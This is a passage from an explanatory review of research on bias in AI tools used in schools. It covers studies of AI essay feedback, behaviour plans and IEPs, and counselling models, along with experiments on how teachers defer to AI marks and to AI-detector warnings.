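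Tan and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback reflected an assumption that Black, Hispanic and Asian students had weak English. Their word lists support this for Hispanic and, to some extent, Asian students, but words such as "spelling" and "grammar" were less common in feedback for Black students. The clearer change in that feedback was more praise and less criticism.

The researchers also measured how much of the feedback consisted of each group's 20 most distinctive words, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic. For the words associated with Black students, the share was 1.0 per cent when the instructions gave no identity and 2.9 per cent when they said the student was Black. It also rose slightly, to 1.4 per cent, when they said the student was White. The share of words associated with girls rose only from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent when the instructions said the student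 was female. These increases result partly from the method, because the researchers chose words that were more common in that feedback. The word lists for race and gender also varied considerably between the two essay topics.

The researchers also tested names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of a stated identity. Black names increased the models' use of words associated with Black students, and names that were not white or male slightly increased the language the models used for students described as unmotivated or learning-disabled. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of stating an identity explicitly, so an audit that changed only names would have missed much of the effect of a teacher stating a student's race.

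### How extra praise can hurt a student

Suppose Amira's essay on closing the main street ignores the shopkeepers who fear losing trade. Her feedback could be praise for a "powerful" account of walking to school, or a request to answer the shopkeepers. The praise may be nicer to read, but the request is more useful for improving the essay. If students like Amira keep getting praise instead of such requests, they will have fewer chances to learn how to deal with objections, even if their marks are no lower.

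According to research that Tan and colleagues cite, teachers, particularly white teachers, also tend to overpraise work by minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Models may have learned this habit from human writing. A teacher who shares it might see nothing wrong with the AI's comments, although researchers have only begun to test how well teachers catch biased output. A school that checks only for harsh or insulting feedback would also miss the problem.

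The best objection is that good teachers adapt their comments to the student. A student learning English may want more help with grammar, and a discouraged student may need encouragement before criticism. Tan and colleagues accept that some tailoring is desirable. But good teachers base it on what a particular student has done or asked for. These models had only the same essay and one sentence about the student's group, and a teacher can't conclude from a student being Hispanic that they need help with English.

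The study did not measure whether the feedback affected learning. A few extra words of praise might do little harm if the comment also explains what to fix. The reduced attention to evidence and reasoning is more worrying, because students need advice on both to write a better argument.

### Changing the gender in the essay or the instructions

A second audit of feedback, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026; first released in 2025), included more recent models. It tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3-8B and two DeepSeek models on 600 student essays.

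In one experiment, they swapped gendered words inside the essays, so that "he" became "she" and "Cowboys" became "Cowgirls". In another, they left the essays alone and told the model that the author was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. To compare the resulting feedback, they turned each piece into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have lists that point in similar directions, so the researchers measured:

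distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists.

They compared the average distance with the distances they got after randomly shuffling the feedback between groups.

Changing male words to female ones significantly shifted the feedback from all six models, while changing female words to male ones produced no significant shift. The two tests used different essays, and feedback often repeats an essay's wording, so this difference may not show that the models treat male as normal and female as unusual. Even a fair model will produce some distance between its two sets of feedback if it mentions the "Cowgirls" in one and the "Cowboys" in the other. The researchers say that the shuffling allows for quotations, but it may not remove this effect completely.

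Varying what the models are told about the author gives a clearer test because the essay stays the same. The effect on feedback was small for GPT-5 mini, medium for GPT-4o mini and large for Llama-3-8B, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models showed no significant change. The instructions changed the type of school as well as the name and pronouns, so the experiment can't show which cue mattered.

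A distance also doesn't measure which feedback is better. Du and colleagues read some of the feedback more closely and found that "John" more often received suggestions and "Emily" more often received orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". The measured difference was slight. Per 100 words, GPT-4o mini used 28 expressions that supported the student's independence for John and 27.1 for Emily. Alex, whose gender the instructions left open, received the fewest, at 25.5, so the pattern is not simply that girls get less support for independence than everyone else.

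### Whether removing names is enough

The evidence suggests that schools should not tell a model a student's race or gender unless they have a specific reason. Removing names from essays is also sensible, but identity can reach a model in less obvious ways. Feedback software may draw on school records that include ethnicity and test scores, and students often put their names in filenames. In a pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a model gave the same documents lower scores when the filename credited them to an AI system than when it credited them to a person. The pilot figures do not show the effect of changing one person's name to another's, but they suggest that schools should remove names from filenames too.

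None of these steps changes the prose. The model at Amira's school is not given her name, but her writing can still reveal her background if she mentions that she translates for her grandmother at the market. The model can also mark down her phrasing without inferring anything about her. In the ETS study, GPT-4o was given no names or ethnic labels, and Asian American students still lost more marks than others.

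Software could rewrite every essay in standard English before marking it. That might reduce penalties for dialect, but it would hide mistakes that students need to learn about and could change what they meant. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no marked essays as examples, and The Hechinger Report suggests that a few examples might reduce the extra points Asian Americans lost. The GPT-4o study of first language included three examples and still found larger scoring errors for some non-native writers. Its researchers suggest choosing examples by students from different backgrounds, but did not test this.

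To find out whether its model is biased, a school could have people mark a sample of typed, anonymous essays and then compare the difference between human and AI marks across groups. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 on a six-point scale. The school would need about 250 essays from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra penalty of 0.2 points, which is about what Asian Americans faced in the ETS study. Few schools have that many essays from their smaller minorities, so a group of schools, an exam board or the company that sells the software would have to run the test, and repeat it when the model changed.

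## Behaviour plans and advice written by AI assistants

Teachers also use AI to write about students for other adults to read. A behaviour plan sets out how staff should respond when a particular child misbehaves and how they will encourage better behaviour. An individualized education program (IEP) is the legally binding plan that American schools write for a child in special education. About a third of American teachers use AI at least weekly, according to a survey cited in Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, and some use it to draft IEP goals. The audits of writing feedback found that a student's stated race could change a model's comments. A similar change in a behaviour plan could affect whether an adult calms a child down or punishes them.

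### The Common Sense Media test

Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, reviewed four AI assistants for teachers in August 2025: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It found racial bias in two tools that suggest ways to handle behaviour. One was MagicSchool's Behavior Intervention Suggestions, and the other was a Google Classroom shortcut that prompted Gemini to "Generate behavior intervention strategies".

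The researchers gave both tools the same description of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with names that suggest a white student and 50 times with names that suggest a Black student, using equal numbers of male and female names. Chalkbeat does not make clear whether each tool had 100 runs or the two tools shared 100.

Common Sense Media concluded that the tools recommended more punitive measures for the Black names and more supportive ones for the white names. Chalkbeat quotes Gemini's advice for three of the names:

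| Name | Gemini's advice |
|---|---|
| Annie | "Consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, and "consistent positive reinforcement" |
| Lakeesha | "Immediate" responses to aggression, and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors" |
| Kareem | Define expectations clearly and teach "replacement behaviors", with no mention of positive reinforcement or of how to respond to aggression |

According to *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), the report described these as tendencies over many runs. The examples show a difference in the support offered, but none is clearly a punishment, and an immediate response can be calm. They also don't separate race from gender, because Kareem is a boy and there is no white boy to compare him with. Neither news account gives the share of plans in each set that were punitive, so the size of the gap is unclear.

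Research on other tasks makes the finding plausible. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on texts that differed in the names they contained, and 18 rated the texts with Black-associated names as more aggressive. A model that does the same with a teacher's description of a student might suggest a firmer response, although Törnberg did not test behaviour plans.

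Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result, but Google switched off the shortcut while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already warned users about bias and told them not to enter students' names. It also said it was working with Common Sense Media on detecting bias and encouraging teachers to review the output more closely. MagicSchool says it deliberately slows teachers down with disclaimers and review steps in tools that write sensitive plans, though it is unclear whether it added any of these because of the test.

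### Teachers' responses to a second misbehaviour

Without the tool, a teacher would have to decide alone how to respond, and race can affect that decision too. In *Two strikes*, Okonofua and Eberhardt (2015) gave American teachers a school record of two minor incidents involving the same student, one of insubordination and one of disrupting the class. The student was named Darnell or Deshawn in some records and Greg or Jake in others. After reading about each incident, the teachers rated how much it troubled them and how severely the school should punish the student.

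Teachers' ratings did not differ by the student's race after the first incident. After the second, the average punishment was just over 5 on a seven-point scale for the Black names and just over 4 for the white names, according to Mother Jones' *Just How Racist Are Schoolteachers?* (2015). Only 57 teachers took part, according to Pacific Standard's *Going to the Principal's Office, in Black or White*, so the size of this gap is uncertain. In a second experiment with more than 200 teachers, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction. Teachers were more likely to see the Black student's two incidents as a pattern and to imagine suspending him.

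*Educator biases and organizational climates, together, produce racially disparate school discipline* (Owens, 2023) reports a larger experiment that used video instead of names. Owens filmed white, Black and Latino boys acting out the same misbehaviour, such as slamming a door twice or texting repeatedly during a test. More than 1,300 teachers each watched one video, described what the boy had done and said whether they would send him to the principal. They were 6.6 percentage points more likely to send a Black boy than a white one. About a quarter of that gap was due to teachers describing Black boys in more blaming language. Owens found no such bias against Latino boys. But teachers at schools with many Black and Latino students judged boys of all races more harshly.

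Sending the decision to someone more senior may not help. *School deferred* (Jarvis and Okonofua, 2021) found that principals, who make the final decision on suspensions, also chose harsher punishments for Black students.

Getting to know the student may help more. *When policy and psychology meet* (Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond, 2020) repeated the two-incident experiment with 243 teachers. Some first read in articles that students' behaviour and their relationships with teachers can improve. Between the two incidents, these teachers imagined a conversation in which the student said he worried about belonging at school. They were less likely than a comparison group to call the Black student a troublemaker or to expect his suspension. They also wanted slightly milder punishment for him, but the difference was not statistically significant.

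These experiments used different incidents and measures from the Common Sense Media test, so they can't show whether the tools are more biased than teachers. But they suggest that teachers may not reliably notice when a tool is too strict with a Black student, because some would have been stricter with him themselves.

### Why one teacher cannot see the pattern

Even an unbiased teacher would struggle to notice the problem. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero that the individual plans for Black names looked "pretty good" to him. He noticed the differences only when he compared all the plans for Black names with all those for white names.

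Setting clear expectations, responding at once and staying calm can all be sensible ways to deal with an aggressive child. The tool is biased in how often it recommends each one for different groups of children. A teacher who reads a strict plan for Darnell does not see the plan the tool would have written for Greg.

Suppose a tool writes punitive plans for 30 per cent of students in Group A and 20 per cent in Group B, even when teachers describe the students identically. A teacher who requests five plans for each group in a year will get an average of 1.5 punitive plans for Group A and one for Group B. In about half of such years, Group A will receive no more punitive plans than Group B.

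The number of plans needed to detect the gap reliably is roughly:

plans per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares of punitive plans. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. With shares of 0.3 and 0.2, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 plans per group. At ten plans a year, the teacher would need 58 years to collect the 580 plans for both groups.

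Even then, the teacher's real students would have behaved differently from one another, so the plans could reveal a disparity but not prove bias. A school district or the tool's maker could do a proper audit much faster by submitting the same description hundreds of times with different names. The people who judge whether each plan is punitive should not see the names.

With 50 plans per group, a test has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 20 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the gap would have to be about 25 percentage points. If the companies ran tests of that size, they could easily have failed to reproduce a real but smaller effect. But people who search 100 plans for any difference in wording will find some by chance, so researchers should decide what to count before they read the plans.

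The companies may also have used different names or a different version of the model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two studies that show how fragile the findings of such audits can be. In one, which used 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same group sometimes pointed to bias in opposite directions. The other repeated name-swap tests in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The companies' failure to reproduce the result therefore weakens the evidence that their tools are biased, but it doesn't show that the tools are unbiased.

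Some gaps are large enough to show up in a small sample. For an experiment in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Michael Hardy of Stanford used Khanmigo's IEP assistant in July 2024 to write plans for a third-grade maths student who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports". He changed only the student's race and the number of blank spaces in the request, which was enough to make the tool write a different plan. After removing duplicates and a few plans for the wrong grade and subject, he had 69:

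| Share of plans that included | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |

About ten plans per group would be enough to reliably detect a gap as wide as 81 versus 28 per cent. But Hardy's requests were unusual, because he typed the student's race into the box for a disability and deliberately gave little other information. His plans also came from nearly identical requests, so they provide less independent evidence than 69 separate cases would. The experiment shows that the tool could produce very unequal plans, but not how often it did so for teachers who filled in the form properly.

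### Vague and detailed descriptions of students

Hardy's short description left the model to fill in most of the student's life. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, tested how much that matters. It had GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, a Gemini Flash model and two versions of DeepSeek v3.2 act as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience.

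The researchers wrote 900 short descriptions of students, covering ten kinds of decision, from college advice to discipline. Each description had 15 versions, one about "a student" and 14 that added a label for race and gender, family income or immigrant background. The models answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, giving 243,000 answers. Each answer had a score from 1 to 4, and the researchers measured bias as the average score with a label minus the average score for "a student".

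The main results combine the six kinds of decision in which answers to the three questions were consistent enough to average. When a description contained almost nothing except the label, the biases included:

| Label | Decision | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | Plans after graduation | −0.59 |
| Affluent | Plans after graduation | +0.39 |
| African American girl | College advice | +0.37 |
| Asian girl | College advice | +0.36 |
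| Immigrant background | Gifted education | −0.34 |

Income had the most consistent effect. Models also underrated Hispanic boys for gifted education and extracurricular activities. They rated African American girls higher, whereas researchers have often found that teachers have low expectations of these girls, so the models were not simply copying human prejudice. Most comparisons showed no clear bias, and only 111 of 756 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

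More precise descriptions reduced the bias. A vague description might call a student "hardworking and engaged in class", while a precise one might give a grade average of 2.8 and attendance of 88 per cent. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with precise ones. For the income labels, it fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. Quinn's rubric similarly narrowed the racial gap in teachers' ratings.

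The improvement in fairness between groups may be smaller than these averages suggest. When descriptions were vague and negative, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. For gifted education, the bias was +0.56 for African American boys and +0.52 for Asian girls. Both count as large biases, but they differ by only 0.04. Part of the drop in bias with precise information therefore came from reducing the effect of having any label at all.

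Precise information about a student did not always prevent bias. One DeepSeek model still had an average bias of +0.29 when given a student's grades and attendance. When judging whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or outside causes, models were harsher on immigrant students than on those labelled only as "a student" if the description was vague and positive (−0.25), but more sympathetic if it gave average grades and attendance (+0.30). GPT-5.2 was the least biased model overall, with a significant bias for only one of the 14 labels. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students.

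This evidence is indirect for behaviour plans. The six decisions in the main results do not include discipline or behaviour, and the models chose from fixed answers instead of writing a plan. The researchers also did not vary students' sexuality, although Okonofua and colleagues note that students who are not heterosexual face a higher risk of suspension.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans, because a good plan combines information from several sources over a long period. Teachers who use it anyway should probably leave out the student's name and race, as with essays, and they should describe exactly what happened and how often.

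But the teacher chooses the words of that description. In Owens's experiment, teachers used more blaming language about Black boys than about white boys who had done exactly the same things. Suppose Mr Hale writes that one student "was defiant" and that another, who did the same thing, "put his head down and didn't answer". Even if he removes both names, the tool may suggest a stricter plan for the first student.

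## Experiments on teachers who check an AI's marks

Schools that use AI to mark work or write plans usually rely on a teacher to catch its mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,339 teachers in Greece by showing them a mark that was plainly wrong.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise in the teacher's own subject area, a list of which parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and the rest read that an AI grading system had.

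The 5 was always wrong, either too harsh because the student had four parts right and deserved 8, or too lenient because the student had only one part right and deserved 2. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations, and the teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

No AI had marked the exercises, though the researchers checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes. The "AI" and "colleague" versions differed only in the label, so any difference between the groups that isn't due to chance comes from what teachers believed about the source of the mark.

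The main measure was the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

Suppose Mr Hale sees the harsh 5 and raises it to 6.5. His gap is |6.5 − 8| = 1.5. It would be 3 if he left the mark at 5 and 0 if he raised it to 8.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
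| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The adjusted difference accounts for factors including teachers' subject, county, age, education and experience. Teachers were less willing to correct a harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003). There was no detectable difference for the lenient mark (p = 0.685).

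Goulas and colleagues use the adjusted difference when they describe the gap under the harsh mark as 22 per cent larger with the AI label. The unadjusted difference is 0.200, or about 14 per cent. On the 20-point scale at Amira's school, the adjusted effect would be 0.6 of a mark.

This is small compared with the error that teachers left in place whatever the label. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3. The average gap was about half of that under the harsh mark and more than 60 per cent of it under the lenient mark, although teachers could practically get the right answer from the list. Some may have thought that certain parts deserved more credit than others, but the main result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by one point.

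Every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much seeing a 5 changed the marks they gave. It shows only that the source of the 5 made a difference when the mark was harsh.

### How firm the result is

The confidence interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so teachers may also defer to a lenient AI. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases in a model that combines all the teachers. However, the separate estimates for the two cases differ by about 0.41 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.28 if they are treated as independent, which would not be significant.

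The researchers registered the experiment before they began, but the public entry, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes a simpler plan. That plan has 600 participants in two groups and compares how closely teachers follow a colleague's mark with how closely they follow an AI's. The entry does not mention harsh and lenient marks or the fairness gap.

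The new measure makes little difference, because for any mark between 5 and 8, the distances from those two numbers always add up to 3. Separating harsh from lenient marks matters more. The AI label moved teachers about 0.3 points closer to the harsh 5 and, on the best estimate, about 0.1 points further from the lenient 8. The simpler comparison, which doesn't separate them, would probably have shown an average move of only about 0.1 points towards the AI's mark, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The finding about harsh marks is plausible, but it needs a replication that specifies this split in advance.

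The sample also limits how far the results apply to other teachers. The teachers in it were older and better educated than Greek teachers in general. The median teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. Goulas and colleagues note that real marking is more ambiguous, and that ambiguity, tiredness and time pressure could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

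### Which teachers deferred to the AI

Under the harsh mark, the AI label had a significant effect in some groups of teachers:

| Group | Increase in the gap with the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.533 |
| Teachers with high confidence in technology | 0.486 |
| Teachers younger than 51 | 0.463 |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 |

The effect was small and not significant for science and maths teachers, and for those who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or were less confident with technology. In *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School, at one of the researchers' universities, Megalokonomou says the people who push AI forward in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors.

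The evidence that the effect differs between younger and older teachers is weak. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the two groups barely differ, because each estimate has its own margin of error. Goulas and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. The effect was 0.394 for men and 0.260 for women, but that difference was not significant either.

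In Quinn's experiment, teachers were more biased when the criteria were vague. Vague criteria can't fully explain the humanities result in Greece, though, because humanities teachers there had the same kind of list of right and wrong answers as the other teachers. Humanities teachers may be more used to treating a mark as a matter of opinion.

### Why teachers might accept a harsh mark from an AI

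After marking, teachers rated the colleague or AI that had given the 5 on a scale from −5 to +5. They judged its ability, its intentions, its fairness, whether it took responsibility and whether they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step:

indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on the rating) × (change in the gap for each extra point of the rating).

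The harsh mark had an indirect effect of 0.218 points through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility. The researchers divide these by the total effect of 0.300 and conclude that ability accounts for about 73 per cent of it and responsibility for about 47 per cent.

These shares add up to 120 per cent. The researchers calculated them separately, and teachers who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too, so the two shares overlap. The direct and indirect effects in this analysis also add up to about 0.34, not 0.300. Using 0.34 would reduce the shares to 64 and 42 per cent, which still add up to more than 100.

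Another problem is that teachers gave the ratings after choosing a mark. A teacher who had just left a harsh mark in place may have rated its source as capable to justify the decision. The researchers put the ratings second because asking for them first could have influenced the marks. They call the analysis suggestive and propose experiments that vary what teachers know about an AI, such as its record of accuracy.

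The explanation also conflicts with the ratings. According to the paper, teachers accepted the harsh mark because the AI label raised perceived ability. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, as the paper reports and Megalokonomou said in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). If the label lowered the rating by one point, an indirect effect of +0.218 would mean that the gap was 0.218 points smaller for each extra point of perceived ability. Teachers who thought more highly of the marker would then have corrected the mark more, which is the opposite of deference.

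A different explanation fits the ratings better. Teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on whether it was harsh or lenient. They may therefore have corrected the harsh colleague more because they disapproved of that colleague, not because they especially trusted the AI. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, training teachers to trust AI less would not help much, because these teachers mostly distrusted it already. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on the same scale.

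Teachers may judge more independently if they commit to a mark before seeing the AI's. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones in China marked 50 essays, then saw an AI's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their marks. No group saw the AI's scores first, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters.

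The Greek experiment also used only wrong marks, so a teacher who ignored every suggestion would have looked like a perfect reviewer. Good oversight also means accepting correct marks. The same researchers planned a follow-up with about 1,500 teachers, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Teachers see no AI mark, an AI mark alone or an AI mark with a short explanation. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but the researchers do not appear to have published its results.

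### Correcting an error and correcting a bias

The Greek teachers did not learn the student's name, gender or ethnicity. The experiment therefore tested whether they would correct an error, and it can't show whether teachers correct an AI's bias against a group.

Still, teachers could reduce such a bias even if they corrected only part of each error. Suppose an AI gives marks three points too low to 20 per cent of the students in Group A and 10 per cent of those in Group B, and marks everyone else correctly. Group A loses an average of 0.6 points and Group B 0.3, a bias of 0.3. If teachers leave 1.584 points of each error in place, which was the average gap when marks were labelled as the AI's, the losses fall to 0.32 and 0.16, and the bias to 0.16. Even teachers who defer to the AI would therefore remove almost half of the bias. If they corrected the AI as readily as they corrected a colleague,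 the bias would be only slightly lower, at 0.14.

This assumes that teachers correct errors equally for both groups. Suppose instead that an unbiased AI marks 20 per cent of students in each group three points too low, and teachers restore two points to each affected student in Group B but only one to each in Group A. Group A then loses 0.4 points on average and Group B 0.2, so the teachers have created a bias that the AI did not have. Quinn's teachers rated the same writing differently depending on a name, so teachers may also correct an AI's marks differently.

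The errors in the Greek experiment were also much easier to spot than a small, consistent penalty against one group would be, because teachers had a list that contradicted the mark by three points.

Some teachers' comments show how a student's background could influence a teacher's decision to override an AI's mark. About three-quarters of the comments that expressed reservations about AI marking raised ethical concerns, mainly that AI can't take a student's circumstances into account. One teacher asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back a year. The teacher may have learned this from the family, in which case it is private information that an algorithm lacks, or assumed it because the child is Egyptian, which would be a stereotype even if it led to a higher mark.

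### Warnings that a student used AI

A machine can influence a teacher's mark without suggesting one. Many universities use AI detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text an AI wrote. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) tested how such an estimate affects marking. In the experiment, 214 university teachers received the same Chinese-language paper about online education, with a report from an invented detector that put the AI content at either 7 or 87 per cent. Half of the reports also showed four ordinary sentences in red, with a note that they needed checking.

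| Average mark out of 100 | No red sentences | Red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "7% AI" | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| "87% AI" | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The higher percentage alone lowered the mark by almost 13 points, and the red sentences lowered it by another 9. With the lower percentage, the red sentences did not significantly change the mark.

Teachers had no way to know that the report was false, and a lower rating for originality is understandable if they believed the student did not do the work. But teachers who saw the high percentage also rated the paper lower for logical structure. Without the red sentences, their average rating was 3.5 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among teachers who saw the low percentage. The argument was the same, so the report seems to have changed how they read it. Teachers who saw the high percentage were also more inclined to ask for revisions or for an explanation of how the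 student had written the paper.

The effect may not be the same size in ordinary marking. The two percentages were far apart, every teacher read the same paper, and only 16 of the teachers had used a detector or similar tool before. No group marked the paper without a report, so part of the difference could come from teachers raising their marks when they saw a reassuring 7 per cent.

The experiment did not vary the student's identity either, but it shows how a detector's bias could affect a teacher's marks. Du and his co-authors cite earlier research in which some detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English writers as AI-generated. Suppose a detector wrongly gives a high percentage to 30 per cent of non-native writers and 10 per cent of native writers, and each high percentage lowers the mark by 12.7 points. Non-native writers would then lose an average of 2.5 points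 more than native writers. This could happen even if the teacher appeared to be in charge and never noticed which students were non-native.

### The 2022 search for tools that reduce teachers' bias

Companies and researchers often say that data will help teachers make fairer decisions. To look for evidence of this, Gauthier, Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *Is it time we get real?*, searched five databases in October 2021 for studies that evaluated a data tool and measured a change in teachers' bias or in how equitably they taught. Of the 359 records they found, only two studies qualified. They searched only abstracts, so they may have missed some studies, but they also checked the references and later citations of those they included.

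Both studies came from one team and examined EQUIP, a program that contained no AI. University instructors recorded their classes on video, and researchers used the program to log who spoke and when. The instructors then saw charts of participation by race and gender, and met to discuss what to change. They also had training on bias.

The first study followed three maths instructors. One realised she let men dominate discussion and began to call on women more often. Another said he had noticed that a group of Filipino students was not taking part. The second study followed six instructors. Their classes moved online during the pandemic, and changes in participation by race and gender were mixed.

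These are useful examples of a teacher seeing a pattern across many small decisions, but nine instructors are too few to show that the charts worked. The instructors were already interested in equitable teaching, and one thought the group discussions might have helped more than the data. The studies also don't separate the effect of the charts from the effects of the training and meetings.

Several of the rejected papers claimed their tools would make teachers fairer but had not measured this. Gauthier and colleagues also found signs that data tools can do harm. They describe research on ClassDojo, an app in which teachers record good and bad behaviour. Teachers were more likely to record bad behaviour by some groups, particularly young Black boys, and other staff could then see these records. Sharing biased records in this way could strengthen a child's bad reputation.

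### A trial that combines student names with AI help

The experiment that comes closest to testing both directions of correction is a registered trial by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), *Teacher Biases and AI*. They planned to have 3,000 teachers each mark one real student's handwritten work, with a randomly chosen name attached. The teachers fall into four groups:

| Help with marking | Planned number of teachers |
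|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 |
| Chatbot with no special training | 1,000 |
| AI assistant trained to give fair guidance | 500 |
| AI assistant trained to give harsh guidance | 500 |

The comparison that matters most for algorithmic correction is:

change in bias = (gap between names with AI help) − (gap between names without AI help).

Suppose teachers without AI give the work an average of 7.0 under one name and 6.5 under another, while teachers with the fair assistant give 7.1 and 6.9. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the assistant has reduced the bias by 0.3 points. If the gap had grown to 0.8, the assistant would have increased the bias. Comparing all the groups would also show whether AI makes teachers more consistent.

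Even 3,000 teachers may be too few to detect a change in bias. If two names are used equally often, 250 teachers with the fair assistant will see each name, compared with 500 in the group without AI. The trial would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in bias only if the change was at least about 0.31 standard deviations. The biases that Lavy found in Israeli marks were between 0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the assistant could eliminate a bias of that size and the trial might still find no significant change. Allowing for differences between teachers could slightly improve the chance of detecting a change, while using more than two names could reduce it.

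The trial is less informative about whether teachers correct a biased AI, because none of its groups receives an assistant that the researchers made biased against a particular group of students. The harsh assistant is meant to be harsh about everyone's work. The researchers can use it to test whether teachers resist excessive strictness, and whether they do so more for some names than for others. The untrained chatbot might be biased if a teacher tells it the student's name, but the researchers do not control the size or direction of that bias.

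A further group could fill this gap. Suppose an assistant recommends one point less whenever the work has a name from Group A. Suppose also that teachers with a fair assistant mark Group A 0.2 points lower than Group B, while teachers with the biased assistant mark it 0.8 points lower. The difference of 0.6 points is the part of the AI's one-point penalty that reached the final marks, so the teachers corrected 40 per cent of its bias.

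The trial was due to finish in July 2026. In August, Monash Business School still listed the question of whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' bias among the team's future projects, and no results appear to have come out since.

### Algorithmic advice on Italian students' choice of school

A larger trial in Italy tests algorithmic help with placement instead of marking. Italian teachers recommend a type of high school to each student at the end of middle school. *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Gender Discrimination* (Carlana and colleagues, 2026) sets out a trial in about 368 middle schools to see whether an algorithm can narrow the gender gap in recommendations for the demanding scientific track. In planning it, the researchers assumed that teachers recommend this track to 55 per cent of high-achieving boys and 34 per cent of high-achieving girls.

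The trial tests two kinds of help. The first predicts whether each student is likely to excel in the scientific track, which should help if teachers misjudge how individual girls will do. The second shows teachers how the diversity of their recommendations compares with an algorithm's benchmark, and lets them make changes before they tell the students. This should help if teachers can correct their bias only when they see all their decisions together. For example, a teacher may have a good reason to recommend a languages track to one able girl, but recommending it to eight in ten able girls and only four in ten able boys is harder to justify.

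With about 32 high achievers per school, the researchers expect to detect a change of at least 7.5 percentage points in the gender gap, about a third of the assumed 21 points, but they could miss smaller improvements. They will also follow which schools students choose and how those in the scientific track perform there, because extra recommendations do girls little good if they ignore them or struggle on the course.

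A narrower gap would not prove that teachers had become less biased, because some girls may prefer another track and teachers may take that into account. To test for bias more directly, the researchers also ask teachers to recommend tracks for invented students with randomly assigned genders. The trial runs until February 2027. A separate Italian project, FBK-IRVAPP's *TRACK ADVISING*, is testing whether predictions from standardised test scores lead teachers to make better and fairer recommendations.

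## Monitoring software, AI scoring and LGBTQ students

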